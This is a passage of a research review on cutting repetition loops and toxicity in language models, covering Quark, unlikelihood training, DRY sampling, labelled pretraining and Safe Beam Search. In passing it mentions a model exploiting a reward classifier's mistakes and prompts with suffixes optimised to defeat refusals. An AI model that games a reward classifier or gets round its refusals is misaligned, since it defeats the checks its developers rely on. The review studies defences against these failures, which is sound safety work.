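The gain from combining Quark with unlikelihood training surprised the researchers. They observe that adding the unlikelihood loss makes the reward rise faster during training. This makes sense because a model that repeats itself less writes better greedy text, which fills the higher-reward groups in Quark's sample pool sooner. The methods also complement each other, since unlikelihood training pushes the model away from a repeated word without showing what should replace it, and Quark supplies complete, varied texts to imitate.

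The scores on real text partly support this. In 52.8% of positions, the maximum likelihood model's top guess was a token that had already appeared. Unlikelihood training barely changed this rate (51.2%), and Quark lowered it to 45.6%. Only the combination, at 37.8%, came close to the 36.2% in human text. So unlikelihood training did more to stop loops in generated text, while Quark did more to weaken the general preference for words already in the text.

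However, part of the combined model's advantage could come from longer training. Su and colleagues trained their unlikelihood model for 40,000 updates, the last 1,500 at the sequence level. Lu and colleagues trained for another 60,000 updates after ordinary fine-tuning. A fairer test would give unlikelihood training the same number of updates and the same supply of generated text. The general idea was not new either, since *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) had already combined the loss with reinforcement learning.

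### What the raters thought

Lu and colleagues also had people rate continuations of 100 Wikipedia passages from 1 to 5.

| Text | Fluency | Coherence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.89 | 2.55 | 1.96 |
| SimCTG | 1.93 | 2.68 | 2.08 |
| Quark | 2.75 | 3.20 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood training | 2.90 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Real Wikipedia text | 4.01 | 4.30 | 4.07 |

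The combined model's overall rating came within 0.2 points of that of real text. Raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the overall rating, 0.35 for fluency and 0.45 for coherence. If the ratings of one model vary by about a point from passage to passage, its average over 100 passages is uncertain by about 0.1. In that case, chance could explain the 0.23-point gap between Quark and unlikelihood training, but not the combined model's 0.87-point lead over unlikelihood training.

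The fluency rating isn't independent of the reward, because the instructions defined fluent text as grammatical, easy to read and not repetitive. A model that only stopped repeating itself would therefore score higher. Coherence is more informative, because raters judged only whether the continuation matched the passage in meaning and topic. Quark and unlikelihood training score the same on coherence, and the combined model scores clearly higher than both. But a continuation can match the topic and still be false, as in the Headlam example.

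### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less of a problem as models grew and their instruction-following training data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

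Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, which makes the most probable tokens more dominant, the looping rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen and 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose answers it was trained on looped in only 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

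They illustrate one such error with a model that has to find its way through a graph. At a junction with five exits, the training examples take the correct exit 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which exit is correct spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. Restating a known fact in a proof could be like returning to the start, since it is always easy, while the next real step may be hard to find. Harder problems did produce more loops, with OpenThinker3-1.5B looping on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

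A second error occurs when several options are equally good. In the graph task used by Pipis and colleagues, small mistakes in the model's probabilities favour the same exit each time it returns to a junction, so greedy decoding keeps choosing that exit. They removed these loops by changing the training examples to slightly favour untried exits.

### What developers use now

The usual advice is to raise the temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. In the graph task, a temperature of 1 broke most of the loops, but the model still needed 67 steps on average where a perfect learner would need 25. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

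Many programs that run models also offer penalties that lower a token's score if it has already appeared. A fixed penalty only delays the point at which the model gets trapped in a loop. Chen and Wang calculate that, with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, the model gets trapped once the repeated token's probability before any penalty reaches 90%. Subtracting 1 from the token's raw score raises that limit to 96.1%, and subtracting 3 raises it to about 99.5%, but the probability in a well-established loop can exceed both. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that such penalties also affect harmless repeats, such as the line breaks that a chat format requires.

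That work evaluates a sampler called DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend a word-for-word repeat. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the repeat. At the default settings, the penalty is 1.4 for a three-token match and 23 for an eight-token match. DRY doesn't count matches across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. This protects formatting, but it means DRY can miss loops in lists and data records, where loops are most common. In Chen and Wang's tests without DRY, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose and in 21% of its structured text.

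Adding a penalty based on how often a continuation has already occurred cut the number of loops from 167 with DRY alone to 34, across 1,800 structured texts from five models. DRY's penalty lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, perhaps because a calculation has to repeat its own expressions. Quark's diversity score would penalise the same repetition. It would also tend to fall as a text gets longer, so it would need changes before being used on a long chain of reasoning.

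Other methods act during training. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies models made smaller by removing weights. It finds that a small change where a loop begins can often prevent the loop, and it trains the model with guidance on individual tokens, which is closer to unlikelihood training than to Quark. *ReasonXL* (2026) includes a repetition penalty in its reinforcement learning reward, alongside rewards for correct answers and for using the right language. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, penalising repeated content 10% more than other content made no clear difference to accuracy or length.

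Reinforcement learning can also make repetition worse if the judge that supplies the reward doesn't detect it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 11.51 for Qwen3-4B before training, 13.58 after one reinforcement learning method and 7.52 after its own.

Researchers have rarely used reward tokens to reduce repetition since Quark. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used them to improve the explanations that a 0.7-billion-parameter model gives for its answers. Quark's diversity score was one of several rewards, each with its own set of tokens. Diversity rose from 0.95 to 0.97 on one dataset, but the model's explanations had hardly any repetition to begin with.

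There seems to be no published test of whether reward tokens reduce loops in reasoning models. Labelling the data would be easy, since a program can detect a loop exactly. If the account by Pipis and colleagues is right, though, a token for loop-free text would make the model less likely to return to the start of the graph but wouldn't help it recognise the correct exit. The model would probably loop less but still choose the wrong exit most of the time.

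## Pretraining with good and bad tokens

Quark starts from a model that has already learned to write toxic text. Korbak and colleagues instead label the web text before pretraining, so their model trains with control tokens from the first update. They compare this with four other ways of using the same scores, and with adding the labels only late in training.

### The recipe

For toxicity, the procedure has six steps:

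1. Split every document into sentences.
2. Score each sentence with Detoxify.
3. Put the good token before a sentence if its toxicity probability is at most 0.00056, and the bad token otherwise.
4. Leave a random 1% of sentences without a token.
5. Train on the resulting text with the ordinary language-modelling loss.
6. To generate text, start with the good token, then block both control tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.

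An invented document might come out like this:

| Sentence | Toxicity probability | Token before it |
|---|---|---|
| "The match finished after dark." | 0.0005 | good |
| "The referee was a useless fool." | 0.92 | bad |
| "Half the crowd had already given up." | 0.0009 | bad |
| "The last train left at eleven." | 0.0004 | none (one of the 1%) |

The bad token stands directly before the insult. The third sentence is harmless but misses the strict cut-off.

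If $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $c^i$ its control token, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\ldots)$$

The model learns to predict the control tokens along with the rest of the text, whereas Quark's loss covers only the continuation. To predict a control token well, the model has to estimate from the preceding text whether the next sentence will be clean.

Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled because this brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3, their reference for general ability, and made almost no difference to toxicity. Their explanation is that GPT-3's text contains no control tokens, so it differs from the training data of a model trained only on labelled sentences.

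The unlabelled sentences probably also help with generation. At the end of a sentence, the model predicts a control token 99% of the time. If the software allowed these tokens, the model could produce the bad one and then a sentence to match. Blocking both tokens prevents this and keeps labels out of the finished text, but the model then has to start the next sentence with an ordinary word instead of a label. It can learn to do that only from the unlabelled sentences, of which there are about 1.3 million if a sentence averages 25 tokens.

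The drawback of blocking is that only the first sentence of a sample has the good token directly in front of it. From the second sentence on, only the earlier text guides the model. For code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad token, let the model write the good token before each new line, and deleted the good tokens afterwards. They don't explain why they treated prose differently. Using the same method for prose would give every sentence its own label, and it would be very easy to test.

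### Why so few sentences count as good

In an online discussion of the results, Korbak and colleagues said the good token went to only about the safest 5% of sentences. The other 95% got the bad token, although most of them must have been harmless.

This is roughly the reverse of the trial by Gehman and colleagues, in which the nontoxic token probably came before nearly every document. Here the bad token is the common one and indicates little more than ordinary web text. The good token, which people use for generation, comes before one sentence in 20 and marks sentences that really differ from ordinary web text.

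A cut-off this strict would leave much less training data if the developer discarded the remaining text. Five percent of 3.32 billion tokens is about 170 million, so a model trained only on those sentences would have to go through them 20 times to train on the same number of tokens. With labels, the model can still learn from the other 95%.

Korbak and colleagues also see a safety advantage in imitating a top group instead of maximising a score. They compare it to quantilization, or choosing from the best few percent of options instead of always taking the best one. A sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.0005 gets the same token as one with 0.0001. Training therefore doesn't push the model to lower the toxicity score further once a sentence is good enough, which should make the model less likely to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments with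 small models don't test it.

### The effect on toxicity

Korbak and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. The training data consisted of 3.32 billion tokens from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose this amount because, according to published scaling laws, it makes the best use of computing power for a model that size.

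They then generated 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. They scored each whole sample with Detoxify. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way and 0.0011 for the model trained with labels, a reduction of 92%.

If Detoxify's probabilities were correct, the ordinary model would have produced about 58 toxic samples and the labelled model four or five. With so few toxic samples from the labelled model, chance alone could raise or lower its score by about half, so the reduction is better described as "roughly tenfold" than by an exact ratio. The reduction was about as large for the highest score among 25 samples, so it isn't limited to mildly rude text.

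These scores can't be compared with Quark's average maximum toxicity, which uses Perspective's score for only the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt.

The labelled model's average of 0.0011 is about twice the cut-off for a good sentence, 0.00056. A model that had learned the meaning of the good token perfectly, and applied it to every sentence, would average less than the cut-off. The missing labels after the first sentence could explain some of the gap. A few bad samples could explain the rest, since a single sample with a score of 0.9 adds 0.0002 to the average.

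Toxicity was still falling when training ended, with no clear sign of levelling off. Korbak and colleagues infer that more training text would lower it further. That seems likely for a small model, but we can't tell from the trend where the improvement would stop.

### Four other ways to use the scores

Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models with four rival methods. They tuned the learning rate, batch size and other settings separately for each one.

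Filtering came second on toxicity. It kept the best 25% of documents, using a cut-off of 0.00078 for a document's average score, and the model trained on them four times to reach the same number of training tokens.

Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity considerably. Welleck and colleagues developed the method to reduce repetition, but here it treats every token of a bad sentence as unwanted. Good sentences keep the ordinary loss, and bad sentences get only the penalty for unwanted tokens, with $\alpha = 1$. The cut-off was again 0.00078, so the loss also lowers the probability of ordinary words such as "the" and "was" in sentences that most readers would find harmless. Models trained this way resisted hostile prompts better than those trained with any other method, but their general ability fell sharply.

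Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-likelihood of each sentence by a weight that depends on its reward:

$$\log p_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})\;\exp\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big)$$

Weighting sentences by reward lowered toxicity only slightly, perhaps because toxic sentences kept too much weight. The reward $R$ is minus the toxicity probability, so it lies between −1 and 0, and Korbak and colleagues used $\beta = 1$. A clean sentence then has a weight of 1, and a certainly toxic one still has a weight of 0.37. At best, this divides the odds of toxic text by 2.7, which would lower average toxicity from 0.0141 to about 0.005. With $\beta = 0.1$, a certainly toxic sentence would have a weight of 0.00005, and the method would work almost like filtering by sentence. They chose $\beta$ by tuning, so a smaller value may have made the model too much worse in other ways.

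Advantage-weighted regression did about as poorly. It replaces the reward in the weight with the advantage, which is the reward minus a predicted value:

$$A(x^i_j)=R(x^i)-V_\theta(x^i_j)$$

An extra output layer on the language model learns to predict the value $V_\theta$ at each token. Suppose a sentence contains an insult near its start. Before the insult, the predicted value is close to 0 and the reward is −1, so the weight is again about 0.37. After the insult, an accurate prediction is near −1, so the advantage is close to 0 and the remaining words get a weight of almost 1. The method therefore discourages the start of a toxic sentence more than the rest of it.

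The comparison with filtering is uneven because filtering removed whole documents, while the labels applied to individual sentences. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls this an "unfortunate mismatch". Filtering by sentence would have left gaps in the documents, and the model would have needed further changes to generate complete ones. The labels also set a stricter standard. The model trained on filtered text imitated the best 25% of documents, while the model trained with labels imitated the best 5% of sentences. Labels make this stricter standard practical because the model still trains on the rest of the text, but the experiment can't show how much of their advantage comes from the standard and how much from the bad text that filtering discarded.

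A finer filter might have been a stronger baseline. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that the advantage grows with model size. But the goal there was to remove medical knowledge, and the result may not hold for toxicity.

Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other tasks, avoiding personal data and following Python's style guide. Training on labels was the only method that always gave one of the best available trade-offs between the score and similarity to GPT-3. The success of labels therefore extends beyond toxicity, although filtering got a better score on code style.

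### Adding the labels late

To test whether early labels matter, Korbak and colleagues took the ordinary model after 50% and after 90% of its training tokens and trained it on labelled text for the remaining 1.66 billion and roughly 330 million tokens, respectively. They used the same text in the same order, restarted the learning-rate schedule, and searched again for the best learning rate and batch size.

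The researchers had to add two control tokens to the model's vocabulary, which had none at that point. They set each new embedding to the average of all existing embeddings plus a little random noise, so that the new token would resemble a typical word at first. Even so, toxicity and general ability were noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens after the change.

Models that had the labels from the start ended up much less toxic than either late version. Korbak and colleagues show the toxicity results only as curves, but they give final scores for the task on personal data, where lower is also better:

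| Labels begin | Labelled tokens | Share of labelled training spent on the first 100 million tokens | Personal-data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | – | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | 1.66 billion | 6% | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | about 330 million | 30% | 0.0023 |

The paper once gives the length of the last run as 3.3 billion tokens, which must be a mistake for 330 million. It describes labelling from the start as two to three times as effective as the shortest run, but the scores in the table differ by a factor of 1.8.

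The late runs used 10% and 50% of the training budget, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% that Korbak and colleagues cite for fine-tuning in other work. The gap grew as the labelled part of training became shorter, so a fine-tuning run of ordinary length on the same kind of data would probably have done even worse.

### Whether it is better never to learn toxic text

Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model should learn desirable behaviour from the start instead of learning undesirable behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. In their online summary, they call this the "Fresh Start Hypothesis" and admit that they lack strong evidence for it. They base it mainly on evidence that large models don't easily forget their training data, but point out that this evidence may not apply when the training actively rewards forgetting, as theirs did.

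In this experiment, a model that got its labels later also got fewer of them. If 5% of sentences were good, the model in the shortest run had about 17 million tokens of good text to learn from, compared with about 170 million in the full run, and it spent nearly a third of that run recovering from the new tokens. Korbak and colleagues write that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. Quantity alone might explain the results in the table above, even if unlearning is not especially difficult.

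An appendix plots a toxicity run with the order reversed, so that only the first 1.6 billion tokens have labels. This equalises the number of labelled tokens, but Korbak and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. The result would be inconclusive anyway, because a model can also forget what the good token means during long unlabelled training.

A model pretrained with labels also learns toxic text, since it still trains on every insult under the bad token. The filtered model saw hardly any text that Detoxify considered toxic, because a document with a single sentence scored 0.95 would need more than 1,200 sentences to bring its average below the cut-off of 0.00078. It still produced more toxic text than the labelled model, so the best result for toxicity didn't depend on keeping toxic text out of the training data.

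Keeping a model from ever learning something may matter more for dangerous knowledge than for behavior such as toxicity. Labeling does not protect against further training meant to restore an unwanted ability, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that its filtered models resisted such training.

Quark's results also suggest that unlearning can work with far less training. Its toxicity run trained on roughly 20 million tokens, at 20 tokens per continuation, and still removed most of the toxicity. The starting model, GPT-2 large, had six times as many parameters as the one Korbak and colleagues used, and it had finished its ordinary pretraining. The tests are too different to compare directly, but Quark trains on fresh samples from the model itself, while the late runs trained on web text. Those runs may therefore have done poorly more because of their data than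 their timing.

Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the pretrained models, but left it out because it did worse than their other fine-tuning methods. The poor result may be due more to the small model or the settings than to reinforcement learning itself, since PPO came close to Quark in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. Either way, Korbak and colleagues did not compare labelled pretraining with a working version of the most common way to train a model on human preferences.

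So the experiment suggests only that if a developer is going to pretrain a small model anyway and can score the whole corpus, labelling all of it works better than labelling only the last half or tenth. Korbak and colleagues write that labelled pretraining is unlikely to produce a usable assistant as efficiently as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that it could reduce how much of that training is needed afterwards.

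### Evidence from larger models

Korbak and colleagues said they weren't sure whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters. They thought the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence that larger models would benefit too.

The published evidence on larger models is encouraging but indirect. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model. Its developers added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data and got good results on toxicity. If a fraction is enough, a developer may not have to score the whole corpus.

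*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) tested toxicity scores and written instructions as labels in training models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, and presents them as an effective way to control toxicity. The largest model trained on 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each, about 90 times as much text as Korbak and colleagues used. Each label covered a whole sample, so labels that cover much more than a sentence can apparently work too.

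*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used the same toxicity test, with 4,096 samples scored by Detoxify. Its model was trained on documents that included their source website's address. Starting the text with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic, even though no one had scored the training text for toxicity. Doing the same with an ordinary model also reduced toxicity, but by less.

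Those experiments don't compare early labels with late ones. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) later did vary when several safety measures started, including a tag from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) for unsafe text.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on when to introduce labels, though it studied ability instead of toxicity. The researchers had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and put each rating before the text as an ordinary word, from "low" to "high". The model they trained had 7.5 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as Korbak and colleagues' model. They introduced the labels either at the beginning or after 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, and in both cases continued for one pass through a mixture of about 106 billion tokens.

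| Labels begin | Average benchmark score without labels | With labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 43.1 | 48.7 | 5.6 |
| After 95 billion tokens | 46.8 | 53.1 | 6.3 |

With about the same amount of labelled training, starting late improved the model at least as much as starting early, as one would expect if the quantity of labels matters more than their timing. Using ordinary words as labels may also have helped, because the model didn't have to learn new tokens halfway through. But learning to recognise good mathematics doesn't require a model to stop doing anything, so the result doesn't rule out that toxicity is harder to unlearn.

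Scoring the corpus also adds proportionally less compute when the language model is larger. Cui and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and that running a trained model takes about two. In the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, the classifier was as large as the language model, so scoring the corpus added about a third to the compute used for training. With the same classifier and a model of 7.5 billion parameters, it would add about 0.6%. A developer who trains several models on one corpus needs to score it only once.

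## Other ways of labelling pretraining data

Korbak and colleagues put one of two new tokens before nearly every sentence. Other researchers have used different labels, put them in different places, and labelled much less of the text.

| Study | Label | Where it stands | How much text has it | What the model gets at generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | One of two new tokens | Before each sentence | 99% of sentences | The good token |
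| *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* | A toxicity score or an instruction in words | Before each 2,000-token sample | 21% of samples (scores) or 35% (instructions) | The label for non-toxic text |
| *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* | The address of the source website | Before each document | All documents in the first 90% of training | An address the user chooses |
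| *Safety Pretraining* | A warning token | At random places inside unsafe text | 5% of positions in unsafe text | No label, but a search that avoids text likely to contain the warning |

### Numbers and instructions

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, a paper from Nvidia, used Perspective to score samples from 15 datasets for toxicity. About 74% of the samples scored below 0.2, and 4% scored 0.5 or more. One version of the method added the label "toxicity: 0.5" to samples that scored 0.5 or more and "toxicity: 0.1" to those below 0.1. The other version used phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post" as labels. Neither version labelled samples between 0.1 and 0.5, and both left some of the other samples unlabelled so that the model would see toxic and non-toxic text with and without labels.

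The models had 357 million, 1.3 billion or 8.3 billion parameters and trained on 192 or 300 billion tokens. The team tested them on all of RealToxicityPrompts, including the toxic prompts. The table gives the toxicity probability after 300 billion tokens.

| Training | Label at generation | 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 37% | 35% |
| Toxic samples replaced with cleaner ones | None | 31% | 28% |
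| Scores | None | 34% | – |
| Scores | Non-toxic | 16% | – |
| Instructions | None | 34% | 30% |
| Instructions | Non-toxic | 14% | 11% |

Training on labels did little to reduce toxicity unless the prompt also began with a label. With the label, the largest model's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.43 to 0.28. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the model's share of toxic continuations would have fallen from about 1.7% to 0.5%. Quark reduced toxicity much more, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on non-toxic prompts.

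The labels did not visibly harm general ability. The largest model averaged 65.3% on five language benchmarks with labels, compared with 64.9% after ordinary training. The team also tested how well the models recognised offensive text and reports that labels helped. Guessing scores 50 on this test, and most of the smaller models scored between 50 and 55, so the differences between them mean little. The largest model improved from 54.7 to 61.7 with labels, but filtering raised its score almost as much, to 61.0.

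The team concludes that instructions work better than scores. But in the main comparison, 90% of the clean samples had an instruction and only 50% had a score. The team also varied the share of clean samples that were labelled, using the smallest model trained on 192 billion tokens. Ordinary training gave a toxicity probability of 36%.

| Share of clean samples with a label | Share of the whole corpus | Toxicity probability with scores | With instructions |
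|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.8% | 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 18% | 16% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 14% | 15% |

With equal shares, neither kind of label is consistently better. The wording seems to matter less than how often the model sees it.

Very precise labels did badly, though. When the team used Perspective's actual score to two decimal places as the label, toxicity probability fell by only 7%. (For the two-value labels, the team reports a 36% reduction in the same comparison but 50% in its table.) This is probably because the model had to learn separately what 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 mean, with fewer examples of each. Quark avoids this problem by using each reward token for a range of scores.

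### How much of the corpus needs a label

Korbak and colleagues had pointed to PaLM 2, which did well with labels on only a fraction of its data. The Nvidia results suggest the fraction can be small, at least for a larger model. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, adding instructions to 11% of the clean samples lowered toxicity probability to 15%, the same as adding them to 90%. After 300 billion tokens, toxicity probability was 18% with instructions on 11% of the clean samples and 14% with instructions on 90%.

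To label data this way, a developer would still have to score the whole corpus, not just a tenth of it, to find the toxic samples, 90% of which had the toxic label in every version. The experiment doesn't show what happens when labels for toxic text are rare too.

The comparison with filtering has the same weakness as the one by Korbak and colleagues, because the labels set a stricter standard than the filter. The non-toxic label meant a score below 0.1, while the main filter removed only samples that scored 0.5 or more. Lowering the filter's cut-off to 0.4 and then 0.35 reduced the smallest model's toxicity probability from 29% to 25% and then 23%, with no sign of levelling off. The team stopped there because clean replacements would have become hard to find.

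A filter at 0.1 was probably still feasible. About 35% of the samples scored below 0.1, which is roughly 117 billion of the corpus's 339 billion tokens. A run of 192 billion tokens would have gone through them 1.6 times on average, fewer than the four times Korbak and colleagues repeated their filtered text. Labels clearly beat the filters that the Nvidia team tried, but their advantage over a filter with the same standard might be smaller.

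### Website addresses as labels

Labels can also come from a document's source, which web corpora usually record, so they don't require a classifier. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, from a team at Princeton, put each document's website address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The loss excluded the address, because training the model to predict it slightly lowered benchmark scores.

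The team left out the addresses for the last 10% of training. This "cooldown" serves the same purpose as the 1% of sentences that Korbak and colleagues left unlabelled. A model trained only on text with addresses did much worse when the address was missing, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%.

The main aim was to make training more efficient. With the label, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match that average. Here the label slightly improved general ability rather than reducing it.

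When its output started from Wikipedia's web address, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than an ordinary model given no address. The model must have learned from the documents themselves what Wikipedia articles are like.

Prompting a model with Wikipedia's address has the drawback of steering it towards everything typical of Wikipedia, including its subjects and tone. A short story written this way would presumably read more like an encyclopedia entry. A toxicity label covers all clean text, whatever its style, so it should change less of the output.

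The address can also affect accuracy. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so the model can use the words in an address it has never seen. Addresses still made training more efficient when they were turned into meaningless codes, and the team concludes that their main role is to group documents by source. But the words must matter when steering with a new address, because a new code would give the model no information.

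### A warning inside the text

*Safety Pretraining*, by a team mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, put the label inside the text instead of at the front. A language model and a smaller classifier each rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher rating. They then inserted a special token, a warning of potentially unsafe content, at random places only in unsafe text until it made up about 5% of the positions.

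The model learns to predict the warning like any other token. If it did so perfectly, the probability it gave the warning at any point would be roughly

$$p(\text{warning}\mid \text{text so far})\approx 0.05\times p(\text{unsafe passage}\mid \text{text so far})$$

The warning therefore makes the language model a safety classifier that can classify unfinished text. Because warnings can appear before the unsafe part of a passage, the model also has to predict whether the text will become unsafe. TRACE similarly estimates the chance that a finished text will be clean, but here the language model makes the estimate itself.

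The prompt contains no label at generation. Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate texts and extends each with its most probable next tokens. It then checks how likely a warning is to come next after each extended candidate, discards the half where a warning is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest. In this invented example, the prompt is "The best way to deal with a noisy neighbour is to", and the search keeps two candidates.

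| Next word | Probability | Probability of a warning after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "threaten" | 35% | 4.0% | Discarded |
| "talk" | 30% | 0.1% | Kept |
| "call" | 20% | 0.2% | Kept |
| "poison" | 10% | 4.8% | Discarded |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "threaten" and "talk".

The search always discards half of the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are. If all four words led to something harmful, it would still keep two. It would also discard two good continuations of a harmless prompt. A fixed limit on the warning's probability would avoid both problems, although the developer would have to choose it. The search is also slower than ordinary beam search. With ten candidates and ten possible next tokens for each, the model has to evaluate 100 texts at every step instead of ten.

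### How much the warning adds

The main result of *Safety Pretraining* is that attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, that a model complies with. It covers more than toxic language, so these figures can't be compared with toxicity probability.

Besides adding the warning, the team had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe web text with explanations of the risks, turn the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and write moral lessons based on those conversations. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of these changes. It then gave every model instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal, and further training on school mathematics problems. The team included the mathematics because harmless training of this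 kind often weakens a model's refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0 and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these with the warning and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The rewritten and added data roughly halved the attack success rate. The warning and the search, a new way of generating text, together cut the remaining rate by more than half. The warning's own effect is unknown because the team introduced it at the same time as the search, included examples with it in the tagged model's instruction-tuning data, and didn't test it on raw web text without the other data.

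Filtering alone made the model comply with dangerous requests slightly more often. The team thinks this is because a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. This supports using labels, which keep such text in the corpus. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, filtering always helped. A model has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, but it doesn't need that ability to continue a sentence without insults.

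The team also compared adding the warning during pretraining, which gave an attack success rate of about 8%, with adding it only during instruction tuning, which gave about 30%. They conclude that safety training after pretraining doesn't remove unsafe behaviour. But the second model started from standard pretraining, so it apparently lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons too. It is fairer to compare each model's rate with what it would have been without the warning. Adding the warning late lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and adding it early, together with the search, lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early warnings still look better, but by less than the final rates alone suggest.

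The side effects the team measured were small. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% after training on raw text and 42.9% after training on the full set of new data. The benchmark table omits the model with the warning. The team found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, although their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

### When to start

Much of the same team then studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the full set of safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained only on safe text throughout.

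They generated text in two ways. Ordinary sampling drew each token from the ten most probable, and Safe Beam Search used the probability of the warning. The best starting point depended on the method and the test:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
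| Prompts with a suffix optimised to defeat the model's refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Including warnings from the start of training should help Safe Beam Search, which relies directly on the probability of the warning. The model then has more examples from which to learn when warnings occur. In support of this, the team found that a linear classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe text using a model's internal activations worked best when the model had seen warnings from the start.

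Ordinary sampling doesn't check the warning's probability, so a better estimate of it doesn't directly affect the text, which depends on how the model has learned to continue a harmful request. The team hypothesizes that a model first needs to learn language and general facts, and that safety data introduced too early may interfere with this and teach only shallow rules. Their benchmark results don't support this well. If early safety data disrupted basic learning, one would expect the model that received it earliest to score lower, but it had the highest average accuracy, at 37.2%, compared with 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1% for the others. It also scored 12.7% on a trivia test, about twice as much as the 60% and 100% models.

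Timing and quantity also changed together, since the four models trained on the modified data for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. The team argues that timing must matter in its own right because more safety data didn't always make a model safer. But the same pattern would appear if a moderate amount of safety data worked best regardless of timing. Separating the two effects would require training models on the same amount of this data at different times. The error bars for ordinary sampling show variation across repeated samples, but not across repeated pretraining runs.

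The result doesn't contradict Korbak and colleagues, whose late runs began with a model that had already learned from toxic text. In the newer study, the model had seen only safe text before the interventions began, so it had much less to unlearn. A developer who plans to use Safe Beam Search has a reason to add warnings from the start, except perhaps where deliberate attacks are the main concern. For ordinary sampling, it may help to train briefly on only safe text first, but one set of small models is weak evidence for redesigning a training run.

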